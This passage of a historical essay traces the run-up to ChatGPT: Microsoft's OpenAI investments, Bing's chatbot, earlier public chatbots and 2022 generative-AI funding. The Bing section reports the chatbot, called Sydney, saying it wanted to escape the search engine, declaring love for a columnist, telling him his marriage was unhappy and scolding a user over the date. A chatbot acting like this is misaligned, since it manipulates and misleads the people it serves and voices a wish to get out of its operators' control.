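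### From Amazon's customer to Microsoft's partner

Microsoft's access to GPT-4 came from an investment that its executives had nearly decided against. The 2026 trial made public many of their emails about it. These are better evidence than interviews, because the executives wrote them at the time and didn't expect outsiders to read them. But GeekWire cautions that the documents it read are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case that OpenAI and its investor cared about money. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided what the emails meant.

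OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the market leader in cloud computing, or renting out computers over the internet. On the day OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Nadella noticed AWS among the donors and asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" In 2016 Altman negotiated $50 million worth of computing from Microsoft over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

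A year later, OpenAI asked for much more: 10,000 servers with the latest chips, to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, one of Microsoft's cloud executives, thought the publicity would help Azure, but told Nadella, "I won't take a complete bath to do it." Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) describes emails from August 2017 to January 2018, when Microsoft executives were debating whether to offer OpenAI anything more. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Scott was "highly skeptical" of one too, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, and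 complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and speak badly of Azure as it left.

This fear of Amazon, which press coverage of the trial emphasized, does not explain the investment very well. Scott wrote in the same discussion that he wasn't sure OpenAI's goodwill alone was worth the price, and Microsoft made no large deal with OpenAI that year.

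Google's progress had more to do with Microsoft's change of mind. In June 2019, Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the message to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal. Scott and Hood then asked the board for $1 billion. In their memo, described in GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, they warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. They also wanted a customer demanding enough to show them what kind of computers Azure needed. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott overruled him because they thought OpenAI's language models were more promising than the alternatives.

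Microsoft announced the $1 billion investment in July 2019. Within six months, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, a deal it kept secret until January 2023. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft had been committing large sums to language models for more than three years. It wanted to catch up with Google, so the two companies were already competing over AI, though mostly out of public view and without consumer chatbots.

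### Whether the $10 billion deal came before ChatGPT

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft announced a further investment of about $10 billion. It had been considering the investment since the previous spring, months before ChatGPT came out. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to put in $10 billion more, Nadella worried in an email that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had once outgrown IBM, according to GeekWire's report of his testimony. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profits. Negotiations with OpenAI began in the summer of 2022.

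The talks became public on 20 October, nearly six weeks before the launch, when The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) summarised their stories the next day. According to The Information, a deal would help Microsoft sell more cloud computing and keep OpenAI's business away from Amazon and Google. Journalists described the talks as advanced in October, so ChatGPT's release cannot have prompted them.

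Semafor reported in January that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for completing the funding round. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because according to TechCentral's summary, investors had received the documents "in recent weeks", which could well mean after ChatGPT's release on 30 November.

It is unclear whether Microsoft would have paid as much without ChatGPT. In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, described a target of $100 million in revenue as the goal that people at the company mentioned most. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed OpenAI to reach it to justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. An investment of that size was therefore under discussion before ChatGPT, but on the condition that OpenAI met the revenue target. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million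 for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. If the target was for that year's revenue, OpenAI was going to miss it by about 70 percent.

Microsoft could have waived the condition. It was already building Bing's chatbot on GPT-4, so refusing the money would have endangered its own product. It could also have used the missed target to negotiate a smaller investment, payment in stages, or a larger share of the profits. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI no longer had to argue that it could attract customers, because it already had more than it could serve.

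Under the final terms, as Kahn reported them, Microsoft would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49 percent until it had made $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 had the same $92 billion target. No draft from before 30 November is public, so nobody outside the companies can say whether ChatGPT changed these numbers. On the evidence so far, Microsoft would very probably have invested billions of dollars in late 2022 or the first half of 2023 even without ChatGPT's release. It is likely, but less certain, that it would have invested the full $10 billion.

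### How Bing's chatbot behaved

The first reviews of the new Bing were good. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later, in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he took it back. During a long conversation, the chatbot had told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was not happily married. When another user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing, the chatbot argued with them, insisting that the year was still 2022, and wrote, "You have not been a good user".

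Ribas explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges in a session and 50 in a day, and later raised both limits slightly. Scott told Roose that problems like these "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta had already reported such problems on Microsoft's forum in November.

Without ChatGPT, many people's first long conversation with a language model might have been one like this. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay and Meta had withdrawn Galactica within days of their release. But in February 2023, Microsoft had strong reasons to keep Bing's chatbot running. ChatGPT had shown that people would forgive a chatbot many mistakes, Google had just announced a competitor, and Microsoft had committed $10 billion. If Bing had come first, Microsoft would not have known how the public or Google would respond, and a front-page story about a chatbot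 declaring its love might have led it to suspend the trial for several months.

If Bing had launched later, it might also have behaved better. Microsoft would have had less reason to ignore OpenAI's warning, and a few more months of testing could have fixed the worst faults. But extra time would not necessarily have helped, since the company had already missed clear complaints during a trial meant to collect them. Bad behaviour also might not have hurt the product much. Sydney's outbursts got Bing more attention than any feature Microsoft had demonstrated, and even Roose remained fascinated.

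Bing had other disadvantages as a first product. It had about 3 percent of the search market, against more than 90 percent for Google, and Microsoft at first admitted only a limited number of users. ChatGPT was open to anyone with an email address and wasn't tied to a search engine that most people didn't use. Bing would therefore probably have attracted fewer users. Google might still have reacted almost as strongly, because search brought in about 60 percent of its revenue and Microsoft was openly trying to take some of that revenue.

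### How strong a backup it was

Microsoft and OpenAI were much closer to a public launch in November 2022 than Google or Anthropic. They had a trained model, a product in trials, a large investment under negotiation and a rough launch date in early 2023. They also wanted to launch, unlike Anthropic and most of Google's managers. If OpenAI had decided against releasing ChatGPT that month, there is perhaps a nine in ten chance that Microsoft or OpenAI would have offered the public a chatbot running on GPT-4 by the end of June 2023.

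Both launches depended on GPT-4, however, so a serious fault in the model, or a quarrel between the companies over money or safety, could have delayed both. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. The partnership therefore made an early launch more likely, but left Microsoft less able to launch early on its own.

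Microsoft's plans are good evidence that the race did not depend on the launch of 30 November, but they don't show that it would have happened without OpenAI. Without OpenAI's models, Microsoft would have had only the older Sydney, which it had been content to leave in a few countries. It might have followed Gates's advice and built its own large model, but by Scott's account in 2019 it lacked the experience and the people to do so quickly.

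Microsoft and OpenAI would have had two chances to impress the public with OpenAI's model. If Bing's chatbot had come first and frightened people, OpenAI could still have released its own version of GPT-4 some weeks later, after more safety training. When OpenAI did so in March 2023, its version drew nothing like the complaints about Sydney, as Bing's chatbot was known, although both used the same underlying model.

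## Public chatbots that came earlier and set off no race

According to The Verge, ChatGPT's developers expected on the day of its release that the public would meet it with indifference or contempt. They had reason to expect either. During 2022 people could already try large language models on websites run by Meta (Facebook's parent company), the start-up Character.AI and OpenAI itself, and no rival hurried out a product in response. If just any public chatbot could have started the race, one of these should have done so. Whether Bing's chatbot, or a chatbot built on GPT-4, could have taken ChatGPT's place depends partly on whether it had what these earlier ones lacked.

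### Meta's BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. Any adult in the United States could talk to it for free. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that Meta started from OPT-175B, its own language model with as many parameters as GPT-3, and trained it further on a large set of conversations and question-and-answer exercises. Paid workers had produced many of these by playing an assigned personality, responding to someone's feelings or looking up facts for a chat.

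For each message, BlenderBot first determined whether to search the web and whether to consult its notes on the conversation. If it searched, it wrote a query, copied a relevant passage from the results and based its reply on that. A separate filter checked the user's message and the draft reply. If either looked offensive, BlenderBot changed the subject.

Meta advertised the BlenderBot site a little to attract its first users. Within days, the company updated its announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), to report 70,000 conversations. BlenderBot probably had fewer users than that, since one person can hold several conversations. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because BlenderBot was open in only one country.

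Press coverage was negative. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that BlenderBot had made antisemitic remarks and was confused over whether Joe Biden was president. BlenderBot also called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "creepy", according to The New York Times (2023). Such replies were rare, but there were enough of them for reporters to write about. Users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages, fewer than 300, as inappropriate, and they complained much more often that replies were nonsensical or off-topic. Some users were also trying to provoke the chatbot. Shuster and colleagues had workers judge a sample of what people typed, and the results imply that about one message in eight was rude. Meta kept the site open and said that public tests were necessary to improve such systems.

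In January 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason for the poor response. He said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). It changed the subject when people asked about religion, for example, whereas ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. Meta had already warned in its announcement that avoiding sensitive topics could make the chatbot less engaging.

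ChatGPT also turned down many requests. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that it had learned to do this from training on human preferences. It could therefore decline in a sentence that fitted the conversation. BlenderBot's filter substituted unrelated remarks, which made the chatbot dull, and still let through some of its most offensive replies.

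It wasn't much use for work either. Meta had trained it to help with everyday questions, such as finding recipes or places to take children, but users had to accept that it was for "research and entertainment purposes only".

### Galactica's three days

Meta tried again on 15 November with Galactica, a language model for scientists that anyone could use through a web demo. The model had 120 billion parameters and was trained mostly on 48 million scientific papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). It could write encyclopaedia-style articles, solve mathematical problems and suggest citations.

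Galactica was strong in its own field. Taylor and colleagues gave several models the names of 434 well-known equations and asked for the formulas. Galactica got 68.2 percent right, text-davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest model for developers, got 49 percent, and OPT-175B, the model BlenderBot was built on, got 8.9 percent.

Galactica was hardly a chatbot, though. Its training text included examples of tasks such as summarising and answering questions, but only about one part in 20,000 was dialogue. Taylor and colleagues suggested future work to train it to follow instructions, a step OpenAI had already taken with InstructGPT.

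Users soon found that Galactica would write a fluent paper on anything, including the history of bears in space. Gizmodo mentions a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Silicon Republic reported that scientists who tried Galactica called the results pseudo-science. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, according to AIPressRoom, and a spokesperson said there were "no product plans" for it. LeCun said the team had removed it because they were "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter".

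ChatGPT, which came out thirteen days later, also made things up. People may have forgiven it more easily because OpenAI had promised less. Meta had presented Galactica as a new way to organise scientific knowledge, and it attracted the people best able to spot false science. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned of wrong answers. Agarwal made a similar point about Google and Microsoft in 2023, when single factual errors caused them trouble because people expect a search engine to be right.

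Galactica is poor evidence that the public wasn't interested, because Meta withdrew it after only three days in response to criticism. Meta might have kept it running, as it had with BlenderBot in August. The episode made a launch look riskier to others. Christina Kim and Liam Fedus remember that some colleagues at OpenAI wanted to wait for something more polished after seeing other companies' unfinished bots fail.

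### Character.AI's public test

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google after failing to get LaMDA released, opened their chatbot site to the public on 16 September 2022. Anyone who registered could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein, Sherlock Holmes or Donald Trump, or create a new character. Tiku (2022) reported hundreds of thousands of interactions in the first three weeks in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, but did not specify whether an interaction was a conversation or a single message.

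The founders said they wanted as many people as possible to use the technology. Shazeer spoke of "millions and billions of people", many of them lonely. The company trained a large language model but said little about how, except that the data was public and came from "a bunch of places", so outsiders could not compare the model's strength with GPT-3.5's.

Every chat carried the warning "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" De Freitas compared this to the notice before a film based on real events that some of it is invented. The warning was a good defence against the kind of criticism that led to Galactica's withdrawal. It also gave people little reason to rely on the site for a report or a computer program, and the company mainly suggested using it for entertainment and education.

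People who found the site often liked it. Tiku mentions Reddit users who thought it was far better than Replika, an established companion app, and one person who said it had helped them through emotional difficulties. Others complained that its filters gave the characters political opinions. The company's Twitter announcement got only about 380 likes in five months, according to Know Your Meme.

Character.AI stayed small in 2022, but about a year after the launch, Quartz counted 18 million characters on the site and $190 million in funding. These numbers show that a chatbot can find an audience without alarming its competitors, though ChatGPT had made chatbots fashionable by then, and it is unclear how much the site would have grown without it. Tiku wrote in October 2022 that Meta and Google still seemed content to show off their newest models in videos. Tiku thought the bad publicity around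 BlenderBot and Microsoft's Tay had made big companies less willing to let the public test their models.

### OpenAI's developer playground

The closest predecessor to ChatGPT was the playground, a test page on OpenAI's website that the company had offered programmers since it opened its API in 2020. A user typed some text, chose a model and a few settings, and received a continuation or an answer. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, so the public in supported countries could open a developer account, use a small free credit and then pay by the amount of text. From January 2022, users could choose InstructGPT as the model.

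Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for making models do what users want, told Heaven that "the same basic models" had been available this way for almost a year before ChatGPT. John Schulman added that the models did not differ substantially in technical ability on standard tests. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also called it "fundamentally the same technology", apart from perhaps a small difference due to RLHF.

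The difference mattered more when people used ChatGPT. Fedus said OpenAI had added some conversations to the training data, which turned out to help a lot. Schulman said ChatGPT was also better at working out what people wanted.

Shuster and colleagues tested BlenderBot against text-davinci-002, one of the OpenAI models in the playground. They asked both about recent news and had judges compare the answers. The judges found BlenderBot's answer more up to date in 82 percent of comparisons and more specific in 76 percent. They found text-davinci-002's answer more sensible in 57 percent, and rated the two models' answers about equally true and interesting.

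BlenderBot did surprisingly well for a chatbot that LeCun called boring. But news was the subject on which it had the greatest advantage, because it could search the web. OpenAI's model often replied that it hadn't heard anything lately about the topic. The test didn't cover essays, computer code or the other tasks that made people share their ChatGPT conversations.

The playground stayed a tool for developers because OpenAI never marketed it to anyone else. OpenAI charged by the amount of text and expected users to know how to phrase a request. People outside the industry had little reason to look for the playground.

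### Which features made the difference

ChatGPT differed from each of these products in several ways at once.

| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica | Character.AI | Playground | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Weaker than GPT-3.5 | Strong in science | Not disclosed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Training for helpful dialogue | Mainly for conversation and web searches | Almost none | For playing characters | For instructions, not dialogue | Yes |
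| Offensive requests | Changed the subject | Weak safeguards | Some filtering | Somewhat weaker safeguards than ChatGPT | Often refused |
| Access | Free to US adults | Free to anyone, for three days | Free after registration | Developer account, mostly paid | Free after registration |
| Usefulness for work | Low | Scientific writing, but unreliable | Low | High for people who could write prompts | High |

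The evidence is clearest that a good model wasn't enough, because the playground offered nearly the same model as ChatGPT for most of a year without any public excitement. A weak model may still have hurt BlenderBot. OPT-175B's low score on equations probably makes it look weaker than it was, since Meta had not yet trained it to follow requests, but the gap was very large.

Free access wasn't enough either, even for a chatbot that people enjoyed. Character.AI was free, and anyone could register, ten weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

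The effect of dialogue training is much harder to separate from the effects of the chat window and the price, because OpenAI changed all three together. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to put the older model in a free chat window, or offer the new one only to paying developers, and see how many people used it.

These cases also can't show how much refusals helped. BlenderBot's evasions bored people and its offensive replies embarrassed Meta, so a company could err by making its chatbot too cautious or not cautious enough. Measuring the effect of refusals would require comparing two otherwise similar chatbots with different rules about what to refuse.

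The most plausible explanation is that the earlier chatbots were less useful for work. ChatGPT was the only one of the five that was free, easy to talk to and good at a wide range of office and school tasks. But because only one of the five succeeded, almost anything unique to ChatGPT fits the evidence. Some of its advantages had nothing to do with the product. A Google employee quoted in a Washington Post article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, thought that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies, and Meta had more than most. The launch also coincided with NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where The Verge says people were soon talking about nothing else. Advertising can't explain the difference, because Meta paid for some and OpenAI relied on a blog post and Altman's tweets. Leike admitted in March 2023 that OpenAI didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

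### Whether ChatGPT was new

LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, became the best-known sceptic about ChatGPT's originality. At an online event in January 2023, he said its techniques were "not particularly innovative" and that OpenAI was no further ahead than other laboratories, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models, he said, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* He acknowledged that ChatGPT was well put together, and later wrote that he was correcting the public's perception, not criticising OpenAI.

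In *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative,’* Carpenter (2023) accepted that the technology was more or less the same everywhere, but argued that packaging and user experience were therefore decisive. ChatGPT had caught people's imagination and was just reliable enough to keep them interested, while Meta's two attempts were not. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, also doubted that OpenAI's underlying technology was better, but thought that two years of feedback from public use had given the company a real advantage.

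LeCun had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor whose chatbot had succeeded where Meta's had failed. But he was right about the techniques, and the people who built ChatGPT said much the same. His claim about the laboratories is weaker, because Meta's general-purpose model had scored far below OpenAI's on the equation test, and OpenAI had already finished GPT-4, which the public had not yet seen.

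Privately, LeCun was more worried than he sounded. At about the time of that online event, he warned Zuckerberg in a lunch queue that Meta should match OpenAI's technology or websites like Facebook could become extinct, The New York Times reported. By the end of January, Zuckerberg had decided to reorganise parts of the company around AI. LeCun's public and private views are compatible, since a product can endanger a company without containing new science. Meta had run its own public chatbot since August, but it took another company's success to change its priorities.

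Technology close to ChatGPT's was already available to the public and had produced neither a craze nor a response from rivals, so releasing a public chatbot was not enough by itself to start the race. But each of the earlier products lacked something important that OpenAI could have supplied in early 2023, so they don't show that a later chatbot would probably have flopped too. A free chatbot running on GPT-4 would have had a stronger model than ChatGPT's, the same kind of training and the same range of uses.

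The earlier cases are more useful for judging how other launches might have gone. Character.AI suggests that a chatbot for entertainment could have grown for some time without alarming Google. The playground suggests that if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, most people might not have noticed until Bing's chatbot came out.

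## Investment in generative AI before ChatGPT

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content. The public chatbots of 2022 changed little, but by 29 November, the day before ChatGPT's launch, people were paying for other generative AI programs that drew pictures, completed computer code and wrote advertisements. Investors had put more than $1 billion that year into start-ups that trained or used large generative models. If a race was already on its way, as Lebow's test requires, its causes should be visible in what people were buying, funding and predicting before the launch.

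### DALL-E 2 and Midjourney

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and gave people access gradually. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes a first group of 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, followed by 1,000 new users a week. In July the company began inviting a million people from its waiting list and charging for use. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents per request.

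OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E in September, when the model had over 1.5 million users making more than 2 million images a day. Both numbers had doubled by 3 November, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). By then, Microsoft was adding the model to Bing, its Edge browser and a new design program.

Midjourney, a much smaller company, opened its image generator to everyone in July through the chat service Discord. The Conversation reported that Jason Allen used it to make the picture that won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. In October, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) wrote in *State of AI Report 2022* that Midjourney's model was already proving profitable, which was rare for an AI product.

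Google also had an image generator, Imagen, and published a paper about it in May. The Conversation noted that Google hadn't released it for general use, so nobody outside the company could check the claim that it was better than DALL-E. Google had handled LaMDA in much the same way.

### Stable Diffusion

On 22 August the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. The model was about as good as DALL-E 2, but "they released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) wrote a week later in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Anyone could download the weights (the model's parameters) and run the model without asking the company again.

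A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, steering towards a picture that fits a written description. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the model's memory requirement at 6.9 gigabytes, which many gaming graphics cards have. The licence allowed commercial use.

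Training the model was also cheap. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that it had cost less than $600,000 and that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and a former hedge fund manager, had paid for it himself. Clark (2022), in his newsletter *Import AI 301*, concluded that one wealthy person could now hire some researchers and give almost everyone a powerful model. The reported cost left out earlier experiments. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* (2022) cites Mostaque as saying that these used 13 times as much computing as the final training, so the total may have been several million dollars. Many people and companies that could never have afforded a laboratory like OpenAI could still have paid that much.

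Stability AI's open-source release undid much of OpenAI's caution. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, lists ten precautions that OpenAI took with DALL-E 2. OpenAI removed offensive pictures from the training data, hired outsiders to look for problems, blocked requests that named famous people, and banned users who repeatedly made forbidden requests. These precautions seem to have worked, since Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL-E 2 to produce particularly offensive material.

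Stability AI supplied a filter for offensive images, but users could switch it off. It had also planned to give the weights only to people whose applications it approved, but somebody leaked them online a few days early. People were soon making realistic pornography with the model, including images of real people who hadn't consented. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible, because it had proved that such a model was possible and published many of the details.

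Until Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, OpenAI could decide how fast the public got access to good image generators. After that, a waiting list still lost OpenAI customers but no longer kept the technology from anybody. Stability AI had given up control as well, because it could not recall files that thousands of people had copied. Outside programmers then improved the model faster than any one company could have. After Google researchers described Dreambooth, a way to teach an image generator what a particular person or object looks like from a few photographs, programmers adapted it to Stable Diffusion in 12 days. In the next 25 days, they cut the memory it needed by 79 percent.

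OpenAI dropped its waiting list about five weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion. The competition probably hastened a step that was coming anyway, since OpenAI had already invited a million people in July. In September OpenAI also gave away Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Latent Space reports speculation that the enthusiasm for Stable Diffusion influenced that decision, though it may also have mattered that transcription is harder to misuse.

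Mostaque told people that a language model would follow Stable Diffusion, and several organisations had already published the weights of models comparable in size to GPT-3. Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, the Russian company Yandex released a model with 100 billion parameters in June, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, released one with 176 billion in July. But almost nobody could run a model of that size at home. At the usual two bytes each, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, about fifty times what Stable Diffusion needed. Training was also expensive, with estimates for GPT-3 ranging from $4.6 million to $12 million before salaries and failed attempts. Companies that held back their language models in 2022 therefore had less to fear from a free copy than companies that held back image models, although running and training language models was getting cheaper.

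Governments might also have intervened. Clark (2022) mentions in *Import AI 307* that Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress, wrote to the US national security adviser to criticise Stability AI's release of its weights. Her letter led to no action that year.

By autumn 2022, before ChatGPT was released, image generation had become a small commercial race in which companies copied each other, dropped restrictions and cut prices. The race did not spread far. Although millions of people were using DALL-E, Google still kept Imagen from general use and did not declare a code red. Evidently, a popular OpenAI product that didn't threaten search was not enough to alarm Google.

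### GitHub Copilot and Jasper

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that stores programmers' code, began selling Copilot in June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year. Copilot uses an OpenAI model trained on computer code to suggest the next line or a whole function inside the developer's code editor. GitHub (2022) reported that 1.2 million developers had used the free trial version over the previous year, and that Copilot wrote nearly 40 percent of the code in files where it was switched on, for popular languages such as Python.

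A month later, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told investors that more than 400,000 people had subscribed to Copilot. That was a strong start for a product with one narrow use. If every subscriber had paid the full monthly price, Copilot would have brought in $48 million a year. Microsoft's total revenue was about $198 billion, so Copilot's success did not give the company a reason to change its budget.

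Jasper sold marketing text. Its founders had been running a company that made website tools. When growth stalled in October 2020, they laid off half their staff and began experimenting with GPT-3. Three months later they launched a program that wrote Facebook and Google ads from templates. By the end of 2021, annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) had reached $42.5 million, according to Contrary Research. In October 2022, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round* (Rogenmoser, 2022) reported more than 70,000 paying subscribers.

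A week after ChatGPT's launch, Jasper (2022) announced that its recurring revenue had more than doubled during the year, which implies at least $85 million. Nearly all of that growth must have come before the launch. The company also said it had "welcomed" close to 100,000 paying customers in two years, which may include some who had since cancelled.

Jasper made far more money from OpenAI's technology than OpenAI did. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected revenue of under $30 million for 2022 and expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Kahn gives the sum of these costs as the net loss, so the loss after revenue was probably nearer $515 million. Jasper had shown that businesses would pay well for machine-written text if it was easy to use, so OpenAI had an obvious incentive to offer something similar directly,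 whatever it thought about chatbots.

### The funding rounds of 2022

Six young companies announced or disclosed sizeable investments between February and October.

| Company | Month | Sum | Lead investors | Main activity at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | February | $125 million | Tiger Global | Language models for businesses |
| Anthropic | April | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Research on safe language models |
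| Adept | April | $65 million | Greylock, Addition | Models that operate other software |
| Inflection | May | $225 million | Not disclosed at the time | Conversation with computers |
| Stability AI | October | $101 million | Coatue, Lightspeed, O'Shaughnessy Ventures | Open image models |
| Jasper | October | $125 million | Insight Partners | Marketing text |

The table excludes Character.AI because the company didn't announce a round of this size until March 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment.

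The six rounds totalled about $1.2 billion, and Anthropic raised nearly half of it. Its round is weak evidence of what ordinary investors expected. Anthropic named five individuals and one non-profit as investors, and no venture capital firm. Three of the individuals, Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, worked at FTX or its sister company. Another, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had funded work on the dangers of AI for years. Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product to sell, and said it would spend the money on infrastructure for safety experiments.

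Cohere, Adept and Inflection are better evidence of commercial hopes, though their investors were mostly backing the founders. Two of Adept's founders and one of Cohere's had helped to invent the Transformer, and Inflection's founders included Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded LinkedIn. According to Clark (2022), in *Import AI 309*, Benaich and Hogarth's report described more start-ups by former staff of DeepMind and OpenAI and a general move from research into selling products. People who knew how to build large models were leaving the big laboratories and finding investors before any chatbot had become popular. Each departure made it less likely that a few cautious managers could keep the technology in-house.

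Professional investors backed Stability AI and Jasper because customers were already using their products. Stability AI (2022) reported that by October more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed its model, and over a million people had registered for its website, DreamStudio, and made 170 million images there. The investment in Stability AI valued the company at about $1 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Weights & Biases reported that the deal closed in August, around the time the model was released. If so, the investors committed before most of those users had arrived. Coatue invested in both companies, so the two deals are not entirely separate signs of demand.

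Some observers already thought too much money was going into ever larger models. On 22 November, eight days before ChatGPT's release, Fortune (2022) reported that Ian Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, saw "a moral hazard" in how far this spending exceeded the resources for AI safety.

### What investors expected

On 19 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, published *Generative AI*, an essay that shows what optimists believed at the time. *Generative AI* argued that the technology could make the billions of people who do creative or knowledge work at least 10 percent more efficient or creative, and so could produce "trillions of dollars of economic value". It offered no further calculation. It said the moment was right for start-ups because models had improved, running them was getting cheaper, and developers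 could finally get access to them. It declared that "the race is on" and predicted that "killer apps" would follow, as they had after the iPhone.

Sequoia had already invested in the field, and the essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch, so it is not a neutral forecast. It also overstates one piece of evidence, saying that Copilot wrote nearly 40 percent of the code in projects where people had installed it, without GitHub's qualification that the figure was for popular languages. But the essay acknowledges that current applications were "somewhat gimmicky and thin", and that nobody had settled the questions about copyright, safety and cost.

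Other investors were writing similar things. The next day, Motamedi published *Words into Action* (2022), an essay for the venture capital firm Greylock on the products people were building on GPT-3. By the end of the month, Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) described a flood of opinions about AI on Twitter, but only a few dozen companies.

Sequoia's essay lists uses in advertising, law, games, design and programming, but no general-purpose chatbot. Sequoia expected the most successful companies to concentrate on particular problems "rather than trying to be everything to everyone", and most products to begin as additions to existing software. OpenAI made the same mistake at about the same time, when it was trying to build expert bots for particular fields. On Lebow's test, the essay supports the idea that some boom was coming, since informed people predicted one and had put money into it. They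 did not foresee that a free chatbot would start it, but the test doesn't require that.

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, announced the H100 on 22 March 2022, and the first systems with it shipped that autumn. Nvidia designed part of the chip, the "Transformer Engine", specifically for Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3. It does some calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster, and switches back where the lower precision would do harm. Nvidia advertised training up to nine times as fast as with its previous chip, the A100. Designing such a chip takes years, so Nvidia must have been betting on large Transformers long before ChatGPT's release.

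The US government considered such chips so important that at the end of August it stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Clark took this as a sign that some officials expected AI to become much more powerful. Nvidia lost part of a large market just as the new H100 arrived.

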